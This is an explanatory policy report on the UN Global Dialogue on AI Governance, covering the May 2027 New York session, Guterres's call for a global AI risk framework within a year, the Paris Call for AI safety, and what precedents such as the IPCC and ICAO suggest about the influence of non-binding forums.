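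The UN also helps governments plan. In September 2026 it launched a "Blueprint for National AI Strategies", an online tool and method for turning an initial mandate into a costed strategy. Lesotho is the first country to use it, according to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (2026). Its planners have to start with how to get computing power when energy and water are limited. The government could use a costed plan to see what it needs, but it would still have to find the money.

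### Would access end dependence?

Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the research group Digital Futures Lab, criticise the UN for treating limited access to AI as a shortage to fix. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they argue that this draws attention away from who profits as AI spreads and whether AI helps development at all. Participants in discussions that ITU organised warned that without deliberate efforts to build capacity, developing countries would remain "consumers of AI shaped elsewhere", according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

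The financing report gives the critics some support. In it, Guterres warned of the same dependence, but he also told companies that neglected regions would become "new markets" and suggested that companies offer cheap services in exchange for access to customers and talent. A ministry that trains its staff on one company's products and stores its data on that company's cloud may find it expensive to switch. The ministry would have more AI than before without gaining any say in how developers build it or what they charge.

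Shared computing centres and open models can help countries that lack AI capacity soon, while a larger say in frontier development would take far more money and time. A government can download an open model, adapt it to local needs and keep running it even if the developer stops releasing new ones. Several countries can share a computing centre that none could afford alone, an approach that participants in the ITU discussions called an "AI commons". The World Bank recommends that developing countries start with "small AI", meaning simpler and cheaper applications. The Panel's members agreed in their November brief that countries do not have to develop frontier models to benefit from AI.

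This is a good first step, but it only partly answers the critics. Open models make a country less dependent on a particular supplier, but their developers still choose the training data, the languages and whether to release the next version. The centres could give countries more influence if they taught officials to test models in local languages and negotiate contracts, as well as use the products. Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to help by giving governments practical tools, such as standards for buying AI and rules on what developers must disclose.

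Governments are asking for more than access. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, and fair access was a prominent theme, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). President Macron of France wanted every region to have its own computing power and models, and to be able to audit the systems it uses. South Korea proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported calls to slow frontier development but warned that this must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". Its concern is that countries with advanced AI could use safety as a reason to keep it from the rest. Models and computers under its own control would help protect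 Pakistan from that, but training courses would not.

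## What must the New York session of May 2027 deliver?

The New York session needs to deliver only what the Geneva session did: a discussion, a presentation of the Panel's annual report and a Co-Chairs' summary. Paragraph 8 of resolution 79/325 also requires the session's Co-Chairs to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" of international AI governance, the only task in the resolution that goes beyond discussion.

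### The new Co-Chairs and their task

The President of the General Assembly appointed the second pair of Co-Chairs on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations. They are Mutryce Agatha Williams, the UN ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Jihoon Cha, the UN ambassador of South Korea. Saint Kitts and Nevis is one of the smallest member states, with about 50,000 people. South Korea hosted the 2024 AI summit.

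Williams and Cha have six and a half months before the session. Their predecessors had just over eight and were not asked to get governments to agree on anything.

Paragraph 8 leaves open whether governments should agree only on which areas are priorities or also on what to do about each one. A list that named safety, capacity-building and children would arguably satisfy the wording, and most governments could accept it within weeks. Agreeing on who should test frontier AI, and against what standard, would be far harder. Governments might dispute even a list, because the first Co-Chairs acknowledged in their summary that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the phrase.

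The UN General Assembly also set no date for agreement on the common understandings. It wanted them as an input to the review of the Global Digital Compact, so Williams and Cha could keep consulting governments after the session ends on 4 May. They must take into account "the summaries of the previous Dialogues", although only one session will have been held before New York. The plural may just be loose drafting, but it would fit consultations that continued into the summer and drew on the summaries of both sessions.

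The paragraph also does not specify what happens if a government objects. The Co-Chairs will look for consensus, as is usual at the UN, but the United States argued in 2025 that the Dialogue did not need common understandings. If the talks fail, Williams and Cha will still have met the resolution's requirement by holding them, and they could report where most governments agreed.

### The timetable

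| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2026 | Appointment of the Co-Chairs |
| Before the session, and possibly after it | Consultations among governments |
| 1 January 2027 | A new Secretary-General is due to take office |
| 3–4 May 2027 | New York session, where the Panel presents its next annual report |
| From September 2027 | The Assembly's 82nd session, which includes the review of the Compact |

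Sources disagree about the date of the review. The Center on International Cooperation puts it in September 2027, while Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) projected an assessment in 2028. The resolution specifies only the General Assembly session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028, so either date would fit.

A review in September 2027 would leave the Co-Chairs about four months after the New York session to settle anything still in dispute. If governments waited until well into 2028, a third Dialogue could take place before they decided whether to keep the forum.

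### Will the Dialogue meet only once more?

The resolution can be read to mean that New York will be the last session unless governments renew the Dialogue. Paragraph 6 names a place and a host conference for 2026 and 2027 only. Paragraph 12 lets the Assembly decide on "the continuation of the terms of reference" during the review, which suggests that they would otherwise end. The Center on International Cooperation likewise writes of what the Dialogue might become "beyond its current mandate".

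The rest of the text suggests that the Dialogue will continue after 2027. Paragraph 5 requires a Dialogue every year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and gives no final year. Under paragraph 6, the Dialogue will "initially" meet at the two named conferences, which implies later meetings elsewhere. Under paragraph 8, the common understandings are an input to "further discussions" as well as to the review. The Panel must also present its annual report at the Dialogue, and its members' terms run until February 2029. If the Dialogue ended in 2027, the Panel would have nowhere to present its 2028 report.

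Paragraph 12 also says only that the Assembly "may" decide, and it sets no expiry date. If governments decided nothing, the duty to meet every year would remain. The third session would then be in Geneva in 2028, with new Co-Chairs and a host conference that nobody has yet chosen.

The Dialogue therefore probably continues until the Assembly ends or changes it. But governments could use the review to rewrite its terms, for instance by adding a negotiated outcome or by holding the Dialogue only occasionally. Either change would normally need only a simple majority. The United States could force a vote on renewal, as it did over the Panel's members, but it would probably lose again.

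### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, while the new Co-Chairs were preparing, Guterres made a much more ambitious request, calling on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Al Jazeera (November 2026) reported the call in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

Speaking to reporters in Barbados at the close of a special summit on AI safety, UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to share an understanding of new risks, have independent ways of evaluating powerful systems, and be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according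 to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

Guterres had been moving in this direction since Geneva, where he asked for common baselines for frontier AI. In September he told a press conference that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also quotes him as saying that slowing down would take "more than good intentions". This is a good argument for outside checks, since a company that pauses cannot know whether its rivals have paused too. But news reports of his November call do not explain who would do the checks, or what would happen to a company that refused them.

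The next day he tied the proposal to the Dialogue, telling the Security Council that countries must use it and the Panel "to build effective cooperation". By this he meant common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, the safeguards those risks require, and work towards the framework. He also wanted to hold AI companies to account the way governments hold the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

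The Dialogue's mandate covers only part of this. Delegates can discuss baselines and testing, and the common understandings could make frontier AI a priority. However, the resolution does not ask anyone to write a framework, and the Co-Chairs cannot create an oversight body. The General Assembly could create one, but its inspectors could examine a company's models only if the company agreed or governments gave them the right by treaty or national law.

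Guterres also spent much of the speech on war, warning against AI in the control of nuclear weapons and repeating his call for talks on an autonomous weapons treaty. The Dialogue's rules exclude both subjects, so a framework covering them would need to come from elsewhere.

The dates align more closely than the mandates. His deadline falls in late November 2027, about two months after the 82nd session opens. Governments could use the common understandings as an outline and the review to start formal talks. They seem unlikely to finish a framework by the deadline, because they took eight months to negotiate resolution 79/325, which has only twelve paragraphs and puts no duties on AI companies.

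### How governments responded

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly accepted or rejected the one-year deadline. The closest any came to support was a statement by the summit's host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, that participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Participants also proposed regional pools of the processors that run AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power. The summit's closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, called for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

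At a Security Council discussion of conflict resolution on 24 November, the Indian ambassador called for human oversight when armed forces use AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). His call relates to the military half of Guterres's speech, which the Dialogue cannot take up.

A meeting two months earlier is a better guide to what the most powerful governments think. On 23 September France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face all told the Council that the speed of development was creating risks and regulatory problems. Xinhua reported the positions of the Council's five permanent members:

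| Country | Position in September 2026 | What it suggests about a global framework |
|---|---|---|
| France | Countries should write rules together within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism | Support |
| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent | Support for the aims, perhaps not for a UN body |
| China | Countries should cooperate and give equal weight to development and security | Support, if it does not restrict development |
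| Russia | Each state should decide its own controls, and any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus | Opposition to outside oversight |
| United States | Rapid progress at the frontier is no reason to pause | Opposition |

Kratsios, who spoke for the United States, also warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. Guterres is asking governments for almost exactly that shift, from talks in the Dialogue to a framework with oversight.

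The American government has taken a different approach at home. In September President Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Within the industry, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

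Incident reporting may be the most promising part of the proposal. The NYU Center on International Cooperation reported that the United States and China had reached a narrow deal on AI incidents by early October. In Geneva, Costa Rica's minister had asked for incident reports that other countries could use. A common understanding of what counts as a serious incident would build on discussions the two rivals have already begun, without requiring either to accept an inspector.

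Recent talks on autonomous weapons show how hard the rest could be. In November, around 100 countries tried and failed to start negotiations in Geneva on a binding agreement, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). If Williams and Cha insist on consensus, they too could have a large majority but no agreement.

### A new Secretary-General

Guterres will be in office for less than six weeks of the year he gave governments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*, his successor is due to start on 1 January 2027, four months before the New York session.

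By 4 December the Security Council had still not agreed on a candidate for secretary-general, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the Council recommends one person, whom the General Assembly then appoints. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica came first in the Council's tenth informal poll, with eleven votes in favour and four against, the Greek news site Enikos reported on 1 December. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana tied for second. A candidate needs at least nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

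Massoud (2026) points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* that the Charter does not specify what happens if the Council cannot agree on a new Secretary-General. A delay in the appointment would not stop the consultations, because the Co-Chairs answer to the General Assembly and governments do the negotiating. A new Secretary-General could still give the consultations less staff support.

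The change of Secretary-General is a much bigger threat to Guterres's own proposals. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argued in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that building on the initiatives he announced in Geneva will be a key task for his successor. They listed the AI Child Safety Pledge, the network of training centres, the Global Fund for AI and an initiative on environmental transparency. The training network has members who can continue without him, but the call for a framework has only his authority behind it, so it will probably lapse unless the next Secretary-General or a group of governments adopts it.

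### The Center's roadmap

The most detailed plan for the Dialogue's first two sessions comes from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Its January paper, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), proposes that governments use the two sessions to write a "Global AI Governance Roadmap". It would be a short text with six annexes, covering AI's risks, the sharing of its benefits and the compatibility of national rules.

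| Annex | What it would contain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI evaluation | Common tests, risk categories and rules on what developers disclose | The United States opposes global governance, and companies hold most of the information |
| Information integrity | Expectations on labelling AI content, protecting elections and the duties of online platforms | Governments disagree about where protection ends and censorship begins |
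| Access to infrastructure | Regional centres, shared computing, data in many languages and a voluntary fund | Nobody has promised the money |
| AI in public services | Minimum standards for buying, auditing and supervising AI that governments use | Many governments lack staff to carry out audits |
| Compatible regulation | Minimum documentation, and templates for recognising one another's checks | Detailed rules differ even where principles match |
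| Coordination of institutions | A map of existing bodies and options for linking them | Existing forums may resist a UN role |

The annex on public services looks the most achievable. Governments decide what they buy, so they could apply the standards without waiting for AI companies to agree or for the United States to accept global rules on frontier models. They could also write the standards into contracts, which would affect the companies that want to sell to them.

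Camelli and de Mooij set out a 24-month schedule in their brief. Governments would spend six months agreeing on the structure, a year developing the content with help from the Panel, and the last six months negotiating a text to send to the General Assembly. Governments have already fallen behind, because they were supposed to endorse the six annexes at the start and adopted nothing in Geneva. If the 24 months are counted from the brief's publication, they would end in January 2028, too late for a review in September 2027.

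The plan also goes beyond what the rules provide for. Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format", yet their Roadmap ends in a negotiated text. Paragraph 8 is the only obvious place to negotiate one, and states had already removed a declaration from that paragraph in 2025. Camelli and de Mooij also expected the Panel to define test protocols and recommend benchmarks, which would be difficult for scientists whose reports must not be prescriptive.

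They supported the plan by pointing to climate change, migration and pandemics, arguing that progress came only after governments combined scattered efforts in a single agreement. Two of their examples, the Paris Agreement and the WHO Pandemic Agreement, are treaties. Governments took years to negotiate them and had a negotiating mandate that Williams and Cha lack.

Their advice on procedure is easier to follow. They wanted online consultations open to every UN mission, regional workshops, and a small group of companies, academics, campaigners and governments to advise on the process. They also wanted participants to organise their written submissions around the annexes. That could help with a complaint from Geneva that contributors could not see what became of their submissions. If everyone answered the same questions about a draft, the Co-Chairs could show which answers had changed it.

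In the Center's November post, de Mooij suggested that the new Co-Chairs, Williams and Cha, use the Panel's work as a "scientific compass" for both the consultations and the session. The Panel had by then published briefs on the loss of control over AI agents and on capacity-building, so the Co-Chairs could start with those subjects instead of waiting for its next annual report. The briefs can set out the evidence, but governments still have to decide which problems to take up first.

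### Why the Center focuses on children

In September the Center on International Cooperation argued that the months between sessions would determine whether wide participation could lead to a common political understanding. It singled out child protection as a theme on which governments could move from raising awareness to cooperating.

Children's rights are a sensible place to look for agreement. The children's coalition launched in Geneva starts from the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which UN News describes as the most widely ratified human rights treaty. Most of the governments that avoided the words "human rights" in Geneva have therefore already accepted duties towards children. The United States is the only UN member that has not ratified the convention.

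The first Co-Chairs have already recorded broad agreement that children need protection, so repeating it in New York would add nothing. The harder question is whether companies should have to test a chatbot for risks to children before they release it, and who should check the results. Guterres gives one answer in his Pledge, but governments have not taken it up. Williams and Cha could put the question to governments in the consultations, where governments would have to answer it instead of making another general statement.

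## Can a forum without binding powers affect how AI is governed?

It can, if governments, companies or standards bodies act on what it produces. For example, a parliament could copy a definition that delegates agree on in New York, or engineers could build a test around it. Other international bodies without binding powers have had this kind of effect, though it usually took years and worked best when governments were also negotiating a treaty. Governments are not negotiating a treaty on civilian AI at the UN.

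The case for the Dialogue has four steps:

1. Every country can take part, so more governments accept the results as legitimate.
2. The Panel gives all of them the same evidence, which narrows disputes about facts.
3. Delegates meet every year and gradually come to use the same terms.
4. Legislators and standards bodies later write those terms into rules that bind.

Supporters tend to stress different parts of this argument. Finlay argues that shared science makes lasting action possible. Mishra and Manger want the UN to be the "anchor for interoperability", a place where different national approaches develop into common principles. Three older bodies offer a way to test these hopes.

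| Body | Began | What it can do | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 1988 | Review the science for governments | A climate treaty after 4 years, binding emission limits in force after 17, the Paris Agreement after 27 |
| Internet Governance Forum | 2006 | Hold a yearly discussion | No rules of its own, but permanent status after 19 years |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | 1944 (treaty signed) | Adopt safety standards under a treaty | First standards within 4 years |

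### Does it help to include everyone?

In Geneva, the European Union called the session the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on AI governance. A universal forum gives small countries a chance to change what large ones talk about, and the climate talks show that this can matter. Small island states have very little economic power, but they campaigned for years to limit global warming to 1.5°C. According to the IPCC, governments promised in the 2015 Paris Agreement to "pursue efforts" towards that limit. They then asked the IPCC for a special report on what 1.5°C of warming would mean.

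Universal membership did much less to keep powerful countries committed. The United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement in January 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. Governments can ignore a Co-Chairs' summary even more easily than they can leave a treaty.

### Does shared evidence settle disputes?

The IPCC is the closest precedent for the Panel. Two UN bodies set it up in 1988, and it published its first report in 1990. The General Assembly noted the findings and decided that year to start negotiating a climate convention, which opened for signature in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, according to the IPCC's *Timeline* (2024). In its own history, the IPCC says that first report played a "decisive role" in creating the convention. The IPCC is not a neutral judge of its own importance, but the dates support the claim.

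However, governments had already planned a use for the IPCC's evidence. In 1988 the General Assembly asked it to suggest elements for a possible climate convention. Nobody has given the AI Panel a similar task, and its reports must not be prescriptive. Governments that accept its findings still have to decide what to negotiate and where.

Later progress on climate change was much slower. In 1997 governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission limits for richer countries, but it did not take effect until 2005. Greenhouse gas emissions reached a record 57.7 billion tonnes in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*. Dawn reported that the world was heading for about 4°C of warming when countries signed the Paris Agreement, and for about 2.8°C under the policies in place a decade later. That is a large improvement, although it is partly due to cheaper solar and wind power.

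Governments also fight over good evidence. IIED's *The critical role of science in guiding UN climate negotiations* describes scientists' role as critically important but "at times controversial". Governments had requested the report on 1.5°C and approved its summary line by line, but Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" it at the UN climate talks in December 2018.

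Something similar is likely with AI. Kratsios rejected global governance in February 2026, before the Panel had met. His objection was about who should have power over AI, so a better report from the Panel would probably not change his mind.

Evidence can have more influence on the many governments that have no settled position. Participants in the Brookings Institution's July discussion noticed that different forums were converging on the same risks, including job disruption, biological threats and cyberattacks. The participants attributed this partly to the Panel's report and the International AI Safety Report, according to Tanner and colleagues.

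### Do repeated meetings build common terms?

The Internet Governance Forum is the closest precedent for the Dialogue. Governments agreed to create it at a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, and it has met every year since 2006. Companies, engineers and campaigners take part alongside officials. The forum has no power to make decisions or oversee anyone.

The General Assembly made the Internet Governance Forum permanent in December 2025, and organisers have copied its format in well over a hundred national and regional forums. Participants get to know one another and can raise problems early. But it is hard to name a law or technical standard that exists because of the forum. Engineers wrote most of the internet's technical standards in specialist bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force.

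The Dialogue has one advantage over this forum, because its next Co-Chairs must try to get governments to agree on common understandings. Without that task, the Dialogue could also meet for twenty years and produce just as few written results.

Climate science provides a better example of how common terms develop. In 1996 the IPCC issued revised guidelines for counting a country's greenhouse gas emissions. The next year, in the Kyoto Protocol, governments required richer countries to use methods the IPCC had accepted. Japan and Germany therefore counted their emissions in much the same way, and others could check whether each had met its limit. The IPCC created a task force for this work in 1998 and has kept updating the methods, most recently in 2019.

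For AI, the equivalent would be a common format for reporting incidents or test results. A small group of specialists would need months to write it. Ministers could not do that in a session where most of them speak for three minutes, but they could ask specialists to start.

### Can common terms become law?

Finlay cites civil aviation, where governments created the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944 to replace differing national rules. She says it contributed to a large fall in accident rates.

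The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a weak analogy for the Dialogue because it has powers that the Dialogue lacks. Its members signed a treaty, its council adopts safety standards, and a country that does not follow a standard has to notify ICAO. Airlines also needed common rules because they could not run international routes unless other countries accepted their aircraft and pilots, whereas an AI company can sell the same chatbot in a hundred countries that have no common AI rules. ICAO's record is therefore a good argument for an AI treaty, but it is little evidence of what a discussion forum can do.

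Two examples from AI are more encouraging. The European Union's binding AI Act of 2024 uses a definition of an AI system nearly identical to the one in the OECD's non-binding AI principles. Tanner and colleagues noted that the public reporting rules in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, draw partly on the International AI Safety Report. The first full edition of that report came out only eight months before the governor signed the law.

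So documents without legal force can shape binding rules, sometimes within a year. But in these cases specialists had written text precise enough to use in a law, and legislators were already working on one. The four areas of convergence from Geneva include no wording that a legislator could copy into a law.

### The lowest common denominator

The most common objection to a universal forum is that its members can agree only on what the least willing of them will accept. The Center on International Cooperation calls this the UN's greatest challenge, and the general wording of the Geneva summary supports this objection.

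Supporters can reply that a weak agreement may grow stronger. The 1992 climate convention set no binding limits on emissions, and governments added them in Kyoto five years later. But the convention also set up a yearly conference where governments could negotiate. The Dialogue has no such procedure, so a weak text from New York could go unchanged.

Willing governments don't have to wait for the others. The countries that launched the children's coalition in Geneva did not ask the rest to join. The Dialogue could record the minimum that everyone accepts and give smaller groups a place to recruit members. That would still leave the hardest questions about frontier AI to whichever countries chose to take them up.

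### The countries and companies that build frontier AI

No developer of frontier AI has accepted a safety obligation through the Dialogue, and neither has the United States or China. Aneja and Gupta think American reluctance is an important signal to other governments, because smaller allies often follow American policy.

They overstate this somewhat in writing of the "absence" of the United States from Geneva, since it sent a speaker. Their main point still holds, because Strickland offered only voluntary cooperation.

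The best argument that a forum without binding powers can affect how AI is governed is that companies must obey the law wherever they sell their products. If the EU, India and Brazil all used the same definition of a serious AI incident, an American company would have a good reason to use it everywhere. Tanner and colleagues reported that two American states, New York and California, had already coordinated on defining AI incidents.

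This indirect route has limits. A company can withhold a product from a small market whose rules it dislikes, if it can afford to lose the customers. Rules about sales also do little about a dangerous model that a company trains and uses internally but never sells.

Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to separate harms that researchers have already documented from questions that still need debate, then use the documented harms to set expectations for companies and governments, including mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines. The Co-Chairs could easily do the sorting, which would save time in New York, but governments would have to do the enforcing.

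### The exclusion of military AI

States limited the Dialogue to civilian AI, so delegates cannot discuss some of the most dangerous uses of the technology. Aneja and Gupta observe that warfare and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the Dialogue. The civilian limit explains the absence of warfare, but police surveillance is a civilian use that governments could have discussed in Geneva.

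Supporters of excluding military AI can point to other bodies that deal with it. The Security Council, whose resolutions can bind states, also took up AI in the autumn of 2026, in what *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) describes as an unprecedented series of events. But each of the Council's five permanent members, which include the leading military powers, has a veto, so it could bind countries only to rules that none of the five wanted to block.

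Excluding military AI may also have been necessary to reach agreement, since Russia and other military powers would probably have opposed a forum that covered it more strongly.

Armies and civilians use the same AI models, so common tests of whether a model follows instructions would be useful to both, and civilian work could indirectly improve military safety. But governments may resist limits on a model that still apply when armies use it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products, according to Tanner and colleagues. A company that promised at the UN never to allow certain uses of its models could therefore lose American government business.

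### Two days a year

The General Assembly created the Dialogue more than ten months before its first full session, a wait that Mishra and Manger called "an eternity in AI timelines". The gap between the Geneva and New York sessions is almost as long. At the Panel's estimated rate, the software tasks that AI agents can complete would become about three to six times as long in that time.

Between sessions, the Co-Chairs can consult governments and the Panel can publish thematic briefs. Tanner and colleagues reported plans for briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different governance tools work.

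A slow forum can still be useful if it works on things that change slowly. It should not try to decide which test score makes a model dangerous, because the tests will soon be out of date. But a definition of a serious incident, or a rule about whom to notify, could last for years and apply to models that do not exist yet.

None of this would help in an emergency. After a breach like the one at Hugging Face, companies and governments need to warn one another within hours. The Dialogue could help them agree in advance on how to do that, but others would have to run the warning system.

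### The Paris Call of November 2026

Governments that want faster results can work in small groups. On 9 November 2026 President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. That evening his office, the Élysée, published their declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Published counts of signatories differ because the list stayed open. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI), and four research and civil society groups. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a version dated the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana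 AI without explanation.

The signatories made several promises:

- Governments, researchers and developers will create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.
- They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.
- Developers will disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks.
- Developers will be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
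- Governments will give whistleblowers secure and confidential ways to report serious risks.

These promises are much more specific than anything in the Geneva summary. The promise on shutdowns is especially useful because it covers models that a company never sells, which national product rules may miss. The common format for results is close to what Costa Rica's minister asked for in Geneva.

The promises also have large gaps. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text does not specify who decides what is appropriate. Signatories recognised the value of sharing information about incidents, but promised only to explore whether a new mechanism would help. They set no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk, and appointed no one to check whether companies keep their promises.

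The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call "lacks teeth" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Before the meeting, CeSIA had already predicted in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* that companies and governments would abandon, bypass or ignore voluntary principles. It wanted an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to help set red lines and verify that countries respect them. Such an agency would fix the Paris Call's main weakness if the American and Chinese governments admitted its inspectors.

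Neither government signed in Paris. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States is not among the signatories, Stanciuc reported. Like the Dialogue, the small group failed to win over the two most important governments. It did better with companies. Google and Meta did not sign, but two leading frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted commitments about their own models.

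It also represents far fewer people. Only two of the nine countries on the Dutch list, Bahrain and Sierra Leone, belong to the Group of 77. Most governments did not help write promises about technology their citizens already use.

Small groups can also be hard to keep together. On 21 September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, the signatories in Paris praised what appears to be the same call as groundwork for their own call.

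The signatories' list of groundwork includes the Hiroshima process, the company commitments from the Seoul summit, the G7 meeting in June and the Security Council meeting in September, but not the Dialogue or the Panel. The signatories may have wanted to mention only work on frontier safety. Still, several of them had praised the Dialogue in Geneva four months earlier, and they apparently did not need it as groundwork.

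### Too many forums, or a need for someone to connect them?

The Paris Call adds to a crowded calendar. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, officials could attend AI discussions at the G7 summit in France, the Dialogue and two other UN-linked events in Geneva, and China's conference in Shanghai. One of those two events, a forum on digital development, began on the same day as the Dialogue.

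Child safety shows how much these efforts overlap. G7 leaders called in June for AI systems that suit the user's age. The UN Pledge and the children's coalition followed in July, and two texts from the Paris Peace Forum in November. A large foreign ministry can follow all of this, but a small one may have only one official working on technology. Duplication therefore does the most harm to the countries the Dialogue is supposed to help.

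The UN could connect existing forums instead of competing with them. A speaker at the Brookings discussion compared its most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's, in that it would coordinate existing institutions without writing new frameworks. The three scholars who wrote for EJIL: Talk! see the Dialogue as a place where governments can compare and contest approaches to regulation, and make them compatible where appropriate. Researchers expect AI governance to stay divided among many bodies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) calls such a set of overlapping institutions a "regime complex". It also contrasts the lack of agreement on AI's risks with the more united response to the bombing of Hiroshima.

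Coordination is probably the most realistic role for the Dialogue, because it needs no new powers and every country is already a member. But the OECD, the G7 and the AI companies have not agreed to follow the UN's lead. They would cooperate only if doing so saved them work or gave them something they wanted, such as a larger audience for their standards.

The Dialogue's organisers could start by publishing a comparison of how each forum defines an incident, classifies risks and reports test results, and then asking the forums to explain the differences in New York. A small country could use the comparison to write its own rules without following every meeting. The signatories of the Paris Call say they want test results to be "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions", so they would have a reason to help. The main obstacle is staff, because someone would have to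 maintain the comparison all year and the Dialogue relies on people borrowed from other UN offices.

### How to tell influence from attendance

The high attendance in Geneva shows that many people thought the meeting was worth attending, but not that anyone acted differently afterwards. The Internet Governance Forum has attracted large crowds for two decades, but its effect on rules is still hard to identify.

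A better test is whether someone with power did something because of the Dialogue that they would not otherwise have done. Several signs would be visible from outside:

- **Borrowed wording.** A law, regulation or technical standard uses a definition that governments first agreed on through the Dialogue.
- **Changed reporting.** AI companies publish test results or incident reports in a format that came out of the Dialogue.
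- **Wider warnings.** Regulators in countries outside the older forums start to receive alerts about serious incidents elsewhere.
- **Use by other forums.** The G7, the OECD or a group like the one in Paris builds on the Dialogue's work and changes its own plans as a result.
- **Money.** Donors commit a specific sum, with a date, to a need that developing countries raised at a session. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asks for "financing & measurable progress".

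Some of these signs are easier to fake than others. Diplomats routinely refer to one another's meetings, so a mention of the Dialogue in a G7 statement would be very weak evidence of influence. A change in what companies report would be much stronger evidence, because it costs them money and may embarrass them. Even then, they might have already planned the change to comply with European or Californian law.

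Governments took four years to get from the climate panel to a climate treaty, and the OECD's work on AI took about five to reach European law. A lack of new national laws by May 2027 would therefore not prove that the Dialogue had failed. It would be a worse sign if the New York consultations produced no definition, reporting format or other text precise enough for anyone to adopt.
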